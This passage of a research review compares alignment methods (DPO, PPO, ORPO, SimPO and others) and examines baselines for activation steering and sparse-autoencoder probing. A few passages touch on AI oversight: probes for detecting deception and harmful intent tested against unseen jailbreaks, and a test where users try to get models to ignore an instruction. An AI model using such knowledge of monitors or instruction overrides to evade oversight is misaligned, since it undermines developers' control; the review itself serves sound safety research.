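| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

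Basic PPO was already close to its best in dialogue, but in programming it made the model much worse than SFT alone. A version of DPO that learned from the model's own programs solved 34.2% of the introductory APPS problems, compared with 18.0% for basic PPO and 44.4% for tuned PPO. A paper that tested only basic PPO would therefore have ranked DPO above PPO.

PPO also beat DPO in dialogue, where GPT-4 chose PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. With a 7B programming model, however, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the 30.0% solved by plain SFT.

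Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for DPO's weakness. Suppose a model can give three answers, the SFT model never gives the third, and the only training pair marks the first as better than the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second answer has zero probability, even if the model gives the third answer 90% of the time. PPO's penalty for drift from the SFT model rules that out. The argument proves that such solutions exist but doesn't show that training will reach them. In a small simulation, though, DPO raised the probability of one answer its data didn't include from 0.11 to 0.23.

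DPO may have been the weak baseline this time. On CodeContests, it solved none of the test problems after one pass over the data, while the SFT model solved 15.2% under the same rules. A drop to zero looks like a failed training run, which a lower learning rate or a higher β might have prevented. The paper's improvements to DPO changed its training data, not these two settings.

Later comparisons have not settled the matter. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave 17 methods the same search budget of three values for each of three settings, which they chose after talking to the methods' inventors. They ran more than 3,500 training runs with a two-billion-parameter model. The top group included DPO, its variant IPO, and REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, but PPO was not in it. However, their version of DPO collected fresh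 answers during training, as PPO does, and their search for PPO did not vary the batch size. They also cite work by Ivison and colleagues in which PPO slightly outperformed DPO on several benchmarks.

The benchmark is also too coarse to rank methods that perform similarly. Its judge was right about 70% of the time. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the method, a true difference of 10 points in win rate shrinks to 4. With 200 prompts per model, two methods would need a true difference of about 24 points to be clearly distinguishable. The best learning rate was also the lowest one tried in 30 of the 45 published results, so many methods might have done better with an even lower one.

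### Eight methods with their own searches

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods that learn from a fixed set of answer pairs. Four of them (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) use a pairwise loss, which depends only on the difference between the scores of the better and the worse answer. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are classed as pointwise because their losses separately push the better answer's score up and the worse answer's score down.

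Every method started from the same SFT model and got its own search over β and the learning rate. The project took 651 A100 GPU-days, about five times as many as the 112-run plan priced earlier. That would cost roughly $29,000 at the same rental price.

The three main setups were summarizing Reddit posts with a 3B Llama model, and general chat with a 3B and an 8B model. The number of settings in this table comes from the published lists of values:

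| Method | Loss | Settings tried, 8B chat | Summaries, 3B: win rate (%) | Chat, 3B: length-controlled win rate (%) | Chat, 8B: length-controlled win rate (%) | Chat, 8B: Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | – | 35.6 | 5.02 | 10.27 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 91.2 | 11.43 | 26.82 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 91.4 | 11.24 | 28.18 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 91.6 | 10.56 | 27.65 | 21.5 |
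| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 90.2 | 10.67 | 28.25 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 92.6 | 10.36 | 23.15 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 91.8 | 10.33 | 23.21 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 91.4 | 10.62 | 23.19 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 87.2 | 10.63 | 20.82 | 13.5 |

Most of the advantages over DPO that earlier papers claimed disappear in this comparison. On 3B chat, DPO has the highest score. On 8B chat, no method leads DPO by more than 1.4 points on the length-controlled score, which is well within the sampling error on 805 prompts. SimPO's lead is 0.8 points, compared with 3.8 to 6.4 in the paper that introduced SimPO and 0.5 in the LSC-DPO paper. SimPO's 2.5-point lead on Arena-Hard is also too small to be reliable.

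The hyperparameter search was not equally wide for every method. For SimPO on 8B chat, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried seven values of β but only one learning rate, because Meng and colleagues had already tuned the learning rate on the same data and a model of the same size. A wider search could have raised SimPO's score a little, so the table is stronger evidence that SimPO's lead is small than that it has no lead.

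The difference between pairwise and pointwise methods on 8B chat is much more convincing. Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, by an average of 5.1 points in the length-controlled column and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Extra tuning can't explain this, since the pointwise methods had 112 settings in total and the pairwise methods only 67. A single lucky setting is also unlikely to explain it. When Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best settings, the lowest pairwise average was 25.7 and the highest pointwise average was 22.8.

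Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. In a permutation test, the split into pairwise and pointwise methods gave the largest difference of all 70, so p is 1/70, or 0.014. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B, but the evidence at 3B was mixed.

This split could come from some other property that the four pairwise methods share. ORPO and ASFT allow a closer comparison, because they score answers the same way, had equally large searches and differ only in the type of loss. ORPO finished 7.4 points ahead. The researchers also tested scores from two other methods on mathematics, which needs no judge, putting each score into both types of loss. With a 14B Qwen model, the pairwise version led by 2.4 points for one score and 0.9 for the other. With a 7B model, both leads were 0.3 points or less.

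### Why the type of loss might matter

With a scaling factor β added, the losses of ORPO and ASFT are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-\beta\, s(y_l)\big)$$

where s(y) is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to an answer. Suppose β is 1 and the better and worse answers score 3 and 2. ORPO's loss is 0.31. If both scores fall by 2.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, that loss stays the same, but ASFT's drops from 2.18 to 0.95. ASFT therefore rewards the model for lowering both scores, although it already ranks the answers correctly.

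Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that such adjustments take up capacity the model could have used on pairs it still gets wrong. They tested this on tiny artificial networks, averaging over 1,000 seeds. Both types of loss were equally accurate when the data had no overall shift in scores between prompts. With such a shift, the pairwise losses did better in networks of intermediate size, and the difference disappeared in larger ones. The language model results were similar, in that the methods differed little on easy summaries or with a small model on difficult chat, but clearly on 8B chat. The capacity explanation remains a hypothesis for language models, whose capacity is much harder to define than that of a network with three hidden units.

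### Fair tuning can help the challenger

ORPO's and ASFT's inventors designed them to make a separate SFT stage unnecessary. Both methods add an SFT loss to the preference loss, start from the base model and have no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared this original design with two alternatives, using UltraFeedback for both stages:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | ORPO, length-controlled win rate (%) | ASFT, length-controlled win rate (%) |
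|---|---|---|
| Original design, from the base model | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| SFT stage, then the original combined loss | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT stage, then the preference loss alone | 24.1 | 16.4 |

DPO scored 23.4 in the same setup. A paper that ran ORPO as originally described would have reported it 8.6 points behind DPO, but the two-stage version is level with DPO. More tuning doesn't explain the improvement, because the original design was tried with 24 settings and the two-stage version with only three learning rates.

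Adding a tunable β parameter improved ORPO and ASFT further. On the chat task with the 8B model, tuning β raised ORPO by 3.5 points and ASFT by 8.3. Without that gain, ORPO would have finished about 2 points behind DPO instead of slightly ahead. On Reddit summarization, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points.

Two-stage ORPO no longer saves a training stage, which was the method's main selling point, but the extra stage can be short. When SFT used only 5% to 10% of UltraChat, the eight methods reached at least 95% of the scores they got with the full set.

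### Twenty variants of DPO

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, took a different approach. Li built a framework called OXRL in which every method uses the same training code, and ran about 240 training runs for roughly 700 dollars' worth of computing. In the largest experiment, Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 20 preference losses, counting plain DPO, using five seeds each. The test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. These are some of the results:

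| Loss | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| FocalPO | 47.04 | 3.27 | −2.73 | 0.17 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

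Comparing 19 variants with DPO at the usual 5% significance level would often make one look better by chance, so Li divided the threshold by 19, to 0.0026. At that threshold, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point and that users may as well stay with plain DPO.

### Identical settings are not equal tuning

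Methods are equally tuned if each gets the same number of tries to find settings that suit it, which is different from running them all at the same learning rate and β. Li trained every offline method in the core comparison at the same learning rate, and used a β of 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. Li's paper describes the variants' settings as published defaults, but Meng and colleagues ran SimPO with β between 2 and 10.

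The same β means different things in different methods. In DPO it multiplies a log ratio summed over the whole answer, while in SimPO it multiplies an average per token, which is a much smaller number. The best values from Gorbatovski and colleagues' searches are correspondingly far apart:

| Method | Best β, chat, Llama 3.1 8B | Best β, mathematics, Qwen 2.5 7B | β in Li's study, mathematics, Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
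|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| IPO | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| SimPO | 1.0 | 20 | 0.1 |

On the most similar task, the best value for DPO was 0.1. SimPO's best value was 200 times higher and was the highest one tried, so an even higher value might have worked better.

SimPO's margin makes the mismatch worse. The loss sets a target of γ/β for the difference between the two answers' average log probabilities per token. Li set γ to 0.5 and β to 0.1, so the target is 5, and the better answer's tokens have to be about 150 times as probable as the worse one's. With the ratio of 0.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend, they have to be only about 1.6 times as probable. At Li's settings, a pair's weight in training hardly falls as the model improves, from 0.62 at the start to 0.60 once the difference has reached 1. With β at 2 and γ at 1, it would fall from 0.73 to 0.27. Li's settings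 therefore keep giving a high weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on the 7B Qwen model, it finished 1.3 points behind DPO rather than 11.5. They used a different model and different data, so the unsuitable settings probably account for much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it.

SimPO's sensitivity to its settings is a drawback, and *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) proposes a method with a single setting that users can calculate from the data. But when SimPO is run at unsuitable settings, readers can't tell how much of a poor result comes from this sensitivity and how much from the quality of the method.

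Li defends using default settings by arguing that most users do the same and that tuning 20 variants would have taken too many runs. That is reasonable for finding which loss works best without tuning, but it does not support the broader conclusion that changing the loss barely improves results. Some variants clearly had unsuitable settings. SPPO's loss rose to 84 and Cal-DPO's ended between 10 and 45, yet both scored more than two points above DPO.

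### What five seeds can show

ORPO's 4.12-point lead over DPO failed the corrected test, but that doesn't mean the two methods are equally good. The published means and standard deviations give an uncorrected 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points for the lead. ORPO would have needed to lead by more than 6 points to pass the corrected test. Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which can't be right if a lead four times as large fails the test.

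After most of the experiments were done, Li discovered that the training code was not using the random seeds it was given. A standard component that orders the training examples had kept its default seed, so repeated runs of an offline method produced identical models.

It is unclear how much this affected the 100 runs. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was exactly the same with all five seeds, which is what the bug would cause. Yet accuracy varied between seeds for all 20, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points each. Li evaluated the models without random sampling, so identical models should have scored nearly the same. The paper doesn't explain this inconsistency. The standard deviations behind the p-values may therefore not measure variation between training runs.

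Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. SimPO again came last, 10.4 points behind DPO. But IPO scored higher than DPO, with three runs between 52.0 and 52.5 compared with 48.2 to 49.6 for DPO. IPO's average lead of 3.2 points has a p-value of about 0.01 in an ordinary test. With three seeds, that is suggestive but not conclusive, and IPO might lose the lead if both methods were tuned. The repaired runs cover only four of the 20 losses and exclude ORPO.

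### Rankings that reverse with model size

The other main finding of the OXRL study is that the ranking at 1.5B turns around at 7B. Li graded the answers in two ways. Strict matching accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible matching looks for a number elsewhere in the text:

| Method | 1.5B, strict (%) | 7B, strict (%) | 7B, flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
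| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO moves from last place at 1.5B to first at 7B under strict matching. Under flexible matching it is fourth of five at 7B, so its first place depends on how the grader finds the answer. Its strict-matching lead over DPO is only 2 points, less than the 2.7 needed for significance on 1,319 problems when each model is scored separately. SFT's change in rank is more robust, since it scores best at 1.5B and worst at 7B under both kinds of matching.

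Model size may not explain the 7B results. Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA at 7B, with the same learning rate. LoRA usually needs a higher one, and SFT's gain of only 0.6 points over the starting model suggests that the model barely trained. To rule out LoRA as the cause, Li compared it with full training at 3B and found almost no difference. But for two of the three methods, the LoRA score matches the original full-training score to the last decimal, which is surprising for separate runs. The 7B results also predate the seed fix, so each is effectively a single run.

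Using one learning rate for every model size is another problem. Mahadik and colleagues estimated that DPO's best learning rate for chat rises between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, then falls as models grow to 14 billion. The rankings of methods may really change with scale, but showing this would require a separate learning-rate search at each size.

### Which differences survive

The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses has the best support, at least for models of 7B and above on moderately difficult tasks. After tuning, the pairwise methods DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO mostly perform too similarly to rank with existing tests. It makes no consistent difference whether a method measures probabilities against a reference model, as DPO does, or uses odds, as ORPO does. IPO's lead in the repaired OXRL runs may be an exception, but it should be checked in a tuned comparison.

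Training data can matter far more than the loss. In a safety experiment with Llama 2 7B, Xu and colleagues kept the DPO loss the same throughout. Their starting model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. An extra SFT stage on safe answers from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%, though at some cost in helpfulness.

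Online training also keeps an advantage under certain conditions. When Xu and colleagues ran DPO on fresh answers from the model being trained, its dialogue reward rose from 0.611 to 0.678, closing more than half of the gap to PPO's 0.718. In the OXRL study, a version of GRPO reached 58.0% at 1.5B, 8.9 points above DPO, using about eight times the compute. At 0.5B it scored slightly below DPO, perhaps because such a small model produces too few correct solutions to learn from. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of fresh answers, since the online methods also use feedback on those answers from a reward model or an answer checker.

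Model size usually affects scores more than the choice of method does. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 75.8% on GSM8K before any of this training, while the best trained 1.5B model scored 58.0%. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat tests, the weakest method at 8B scored 20.8, while the strongest at 3B scored 11.4. Very small models may also be poor substitutes for larger ones. When Mahadik and colleagues had two LLM judges rank the same nine DPO settings, the two judges' rankings correlated at 0.90 or more for every model from 1.7B parameters up, but at −0.27 for the 0.6B model.

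Differences between methods can also be limited to the task the models were trained on. Li compared five methods across tasks at 1.5B, using training problems from GSM8K. The models' scores differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, or 8.9 without the badly configured SimPO, but by no more than 0.6 points on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

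## Simple baselines for steering and probing language models

Some alignment techniques, unlike preference optimization, work with a model's internal activity while it runs and don't change its weights. The strongest baseline for these techniques is often a written instruction or a small classifier, both of which require almost no compute.

### Steering, probing and sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. Steering changes these numbers while the model writes, in order to change its behavior. The simplest version adds a fixed steering vector w, multiplied by a strength α:

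$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Difference-in-means is one way to get w that takes little compute. A researcher averages the activations over texts that contain a concept, does the same for texts that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first.

Probing leaves the activations unchanged and reads a property from them, such as whether the model is being deceptive or the user intends harm. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the property is probably present. Training the probe is ordinary logistic regression on labeled examples.

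Both techniques require the researcher to know in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for candidate concepts without labels, in two steps:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step turns the activations h into a much longer list z, in which the function f sets all but a few entries to zero. The second step rebuilds h from the remaining entries. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active entries. Each entry is a candidate feature, and another language model usually labels it by reading the texts that activate it most. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to one understandable concept, which they could use for steering or probing.

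### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering and detection methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma 2 models, at two layers each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published feature labels of existing SAEs, so every concept should have had a matching feature. GPT-4o-mini wrote example answers containing each concept. The 144 training examples for each concept cost less than $0.00006 each, or under a cent in total.

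In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method tries to work the concept into the answer. An LLM judge grades the concept, the relevance to the instruction and the fluency from 0 to 2, and the harmonic mean of the three is the score. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single zero makes the whole score zero. The detection test measures the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher rating than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. These are averages over the four layers:

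| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| SFT, smaller model only | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (the paper's new method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with training data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
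| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept to be included, and the researchers put it before the user's request. Prompting steered better than every other method, even though the steering methods got more tuning. For each concept, the researchers tried each steering method at 14 strengths, chose the best strength on five instructions and scored it on five others, while prompting got one attempt.

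Leaving out prompting would have reversed the conclusion about ReFT-r1. It leads difference-in-means by 0.304 but trails prompting by 0.351.

The detection results are weaker evidence about hard cases such as deception. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so many of the concepts must have been easy to recognize from vocabulary. The SAE scores also depend on the automatic labels. When Wu, Arora and colleagues used training data to choose the features, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

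### Weak baselines inside AxBench

One of AxBench's own methods was badly undertuned. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, a follow-up with several of the same researchers, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) again trained simple steering vectors to imitate the example answers, but varied the steering strength during training and gave each combination of method and training objective a search of 72 runs. The vectors averaged 0.65 over the same four layers, compared with 0.026 for AxBench's supervised vector. That is higher than the scores of both ReFT-r1 and LoRA in the original table.

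LoRA was probably underrated too. On the smaller, two-billion-parameter model, it scored about 0.64 in AxBench, while Wu, Yu and colleagues got 0.71 and 0.72 at the two layers with the same kind of training objective. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for a LoRA whose rate, presumably the learning rate, was selected by steering score. Prompting scored 0.70 and 0.73 on that model in AxBench, so its lead over fine-tuning there seems to have come from poor tuning. On the nine-billion-parameter model, prompting scored about 1.07 and kept its lead in the follow-up.

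### Steering methods that caught up

Wu, Yu and colleagues also introduced RePS, which trains steering with a preference loss based on SimPO's. At two billion parameters, its best version beat prompting at both layers, by 0.10 and 0.07. It trailed prompting by 0.18 at nine billion parameters and by 0.28 at 27 billion.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents FLAS, a network that reads a description of a concept and moves the activations in several small steps. On concepts it had not been trained on, FLAS scored 1.015 on the smaller model, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On the larger model it scored 1.113, compared with 1.091 for prompting. That lead of 0.022 is small compared with the 95% confidence interval on the smaller model, which is about ±0.046. FLAS also needs far more preparation than a prompt. The version for the smaller model has 98 million trained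 parameters and was trained on 16,000 concepts. When trained on 1,900 concepts, it still scored below prompting.

The FLAS results table takes its baseline scores from earlier papers. For RePS on the smaller model, it lists 0.606, the score of the simplest version, although another version had scored 0.805 at the same layer. FLAS scored 1.025 on the corresponding test, so using the higher RePS score reduces its lead from 0.42 to 0.22.

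In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a prompt changes a model's activations. They found strong changes at some tokens and hardly any at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They then trained steering methods to imitate the uneven pattern, optionally using only examples where the prompt had worked. They report that the results compare favorably with prompting on AxBench.

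A higher AxBench score can hide damage elsewhere, because the benchmark checks only relevance and fluency for side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods in October 2026 and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and safety. Some steering methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's A-PSR, beat prompting on the AxBench score. But none expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without more side effects overall. Part of the trade-off is visible in these results for the smaller model, on 50 concepts and English instructions. Each column is a change on a scale from 0 to 2:

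| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.671 | 0.146 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly than prompting but loses more than four times as much relevance. Which is better depends on the user, but the overall comparison averages eleven side effects with equal weight. FLAS may be a weak baseline in this study because Yang, Jiang and colleagues appear to have trained it on 500 concepts, fewer than it needed to beat prompting in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

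Steering has a clearer advantage when users try to override an instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues told models to avoid certain behaviors, then prompted them to ignore that rule. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a prompt placed before the request scored 0.275 at suppressing the behavior, while a RePS steering vector scored 0.734. On the ordinary suppression test, which uses a different set of concepts and no attacks, prompting scored higher, at 1.258 to steering's 1.031. A team worried about hostile users would therefore have a good reason to use steering.

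### The defense of SAE steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong SAE features. People usually choose a feature by the texts that activate it, but those texts predict its steering effect poorly. Choosing features by their influence on the model's output closed most of the gap to the supervised methods. This fits AxBench's finding that choosing features for better detection did not improve steering.

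In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabeled SAE features using tags from Stack Exchange posts. On several Stack Exchange sites, SAE steering scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though still below prompting. This comparison favors SAEs, because the procedure keeps only the best-matching features and so tests concepts that the SAE is likely to contain, while the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own list of concepts. The LoRA baseline was also low, at about 0.6 for that model, whereas Wu, Yu and colleagues' plain steering vectors had reached 0.79 at one layer.

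Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters if the question is how well an SAE has captured a model's concepts. But someone who just wants to control the model has no reason to ignore training that developers have already done.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help with probing. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page, and trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers, with ten settings tried for each.

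Their main test imitates a practitioner choosing among several tools. For each task, they picked the baseline with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They then added the SAE probes to the choices and repeated the selection. Any increase in the test score measures what SAEs add to the tools people already have, just as a search technique can be tested by adding it to a strong system.

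With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better under difficult conditions, so they also tried very little data and very unequal classes. The procedure picked SAE probes more often, for up to 40 tasks, but the average score again did not improve. Validation scores are a poor guide when training data is mislabeled or when test data differs from training data, so for these two conditions they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse in both.

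In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the project, the researchers write that they wanted SAEs to win, but that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. For instance, SAE probes that combined information from all tokens sometimes beat ordinary probes that read only the last one. The SAE probes lost their consistent advantage when compared with a baseline that also combined information across tokens.

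### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had worked extensively on SAEs, published a similar account in 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already be useful for some practical task. They chose to test them on recognizing harmful intent in users' requests. They trained probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

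A linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar examples. The team suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, so they trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also lost 0.04 to 0.05 on the unfamiliar examples, so the SAE was probably discarding relevant information.

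The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They cite other negative results, including Apollo Research's finding that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behavior. They also warn against reading too much into any single task, since harmful intent might be a poor match for SAEs.

Another missing baseline is an SAE with part of its network frozen at random values, which limits what it can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares such SAEs with trained ones. With five features per probe, the frozen versions were only 3–8% behind. Like random rewards in reasoning research, this control suggests that much of a good score can come from something other than what the method is supposed to have learned.

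### Discovery instead of control

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that SAEs may do worse at acting on known concepts, but argues that steering and probing are the wrong tests because the user supplies the concept. SAEs can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, such as an unknown source of bias in a model's decisions or an unexpected predictor of a health outcome. Prompting can't replace this use, because the person writing the prompt has to know what to ask for.

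Smith and colleagues' own project supports this argument. While examining SAE features, they noticed one that responded to question marks and discovered that only their harmless examples contained questions. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting punctuation. They cleaned the data before training the linear probe, so SAEs contributed to the probe result that made SAEs look unnecessary.

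Kantamneni and colleagues also found similar flaws in datasets by looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary linear probe. Showing that SAEs are useful for finding such flaws therefore requires comparing how many real ones people find in the same amount of time with an SAE, with a probe and by reading the data.

### Why researchers left out cheap baselines

A small budget can't explain why a paper omits prompting or a linear probe. Prompting requires no training, and logistic regression on stored activations takes very little compute, far less than training an SAE. Prompting also takes less compute to evaluate. Choosing steering strengths for one method at one AxBench layer means generating and grading 70,000 answers (500 concepts, 10 instructions and 14 strengths), while prompting needs at most 5,000. Research on recommender systems has similarly neglected baselines that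 need little compute.

A more charitable explanation is that many of these researchers wanted to understand a mechanism. Someone studying how a model represents a bridge learns little from asking it to write about bridges. Kantamneni and colleagues note that most earlier SAE work measured success by proxies such as reconstruction error, which have no obvious prompting baseline. This is reasonable for basic research, but not when the same paper presents its method as a practical way to control or monitor models, since users will compare it with the methods they already have.

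Steering methods probably went without comparison to prompting partly because separate communities worked on the two. Interpretability researchers developed most steering methods and tended to compare them with one another, often on small tests, while people building products used prompting every day. A baseline that needs little compute can also be hard to think of, as with the probes that combine information across tokens.

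Reviewers may not have asked for a prompting baseline. None of these studies examined peer reviews, but what happened after AxBench fits that explanation. Once this public benchmark included results for prompting, the papers on RePS, FLAS, A-PSR and relabeled SAE features all compared their methods with it. These papers were written in response to AxBench, so they can't show how the wider field behaves. But the cost of prompting hadn't changed, so habit and expectations are more plausible causes than money.

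### A more capable model as a baseline

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) apply a similar argument to safety benchmarks. They compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability and training compute. A developer could therefore make a model more capable and present its higher score as progress in safety.

One way to guard against this is to predict the safety score from general ability and count only the points above that prediction. Suppose a new model scores 70 on a safety test and its predecessor scored 60. If other models as capable as the new one average 68, only 2 of the 10 points gained are left to attribute to safety. This correction matters most when the two models differ in size or pretraining. In the preference optimization tables, every method starts from the same model, which removes most of the problem.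 Further training can still raise general ability, however.

A strong correlation between benchmark scores and general capability weakens the claim that a particular safety method deserves credit for an improvement. The benchmark still has value, because a more capable model may really give fewer false or harmful answers, and its users benefit whatever the cause.

Later steering results show that greater model ability can raise or lower scores. In AxBench, prompting the larger Gemma 2 model scored 1.07, higher than FLAS later reached on the smaller one, though on a different list of concepts. But in Wu, Yu and colleagues' attack test, the prompt placed before the request scored 0.561 at nine billion parameters and only 0.275 at 27 billion. They suggest that models that are better at following instructions also follow the attacker's more closely. On a test like that, a safety method that kept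 the score from falling as models grew would be real progress.

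## How much to discount a reported gain, and how to run a fair comparison cheaply

Most readers of a paper on a new alignment method can't retrain the models. But they can usually estimate a rough range for the true gain from the paper's tables and appendix, together with a few papers by other groups.

### A reading procedure

1. Look for the strongest rival and the simplest one. The strongest is whatever scores best in the same setup in any paper, including methods that take more compute. The simplest is often tuned DPO, or an old method given the new method's extra ingredients.
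2. Count the settings tried for each method, including any setting that only the new method has, and note how the team picked the winner.
3. Look up the baselines' scores in papers by other groups that used the same starting model, preference data and judge.
4. Check that one judge scored every model and that raw and length-controlled win rates agree. Then look for repeated training runs. If the paper gives no error bars, calculate the sampling error from the number of prompts.
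5. Estimate each term of the accounting identity, subtract it from the reported gain, and keep a range.

### Applying it to HyPO

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, proposed a small change to DPO called HyPO. Let Δ_θ be the log probability of the better answer minus that of the worse one under the model in training, and Δ_ref the same difference under the frozen reference model. DPO's loss depends on Δ_θ − Δ_ref. HyPO's loss for a pair is

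$$ \mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})]\big)$$

If the reference model gives the worse answer a higher probability, Δ_ref is negative, and DPO lowers the pair's weight as soon as the trained model favors that answer less than the reference does. With β at 1, Δ_ref at −3 and Δ_θ at −1, the trained model still favors the worse answer, but DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.12. HyPO treats the negative Δ_ref as zero and gives the pair a weight of 0.73. With β at 0.01, the weights are 0.495 and 0.502, so HyPO's change matters at that value only for pairs with much larger differences, which long answers can have.

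The full version of HyPO has two more ingredients. Its reference is a model already trained with SimPO instead of the SFT model, and its loss demands an extra margin of 10. These are the length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B, starting from the SFT model:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
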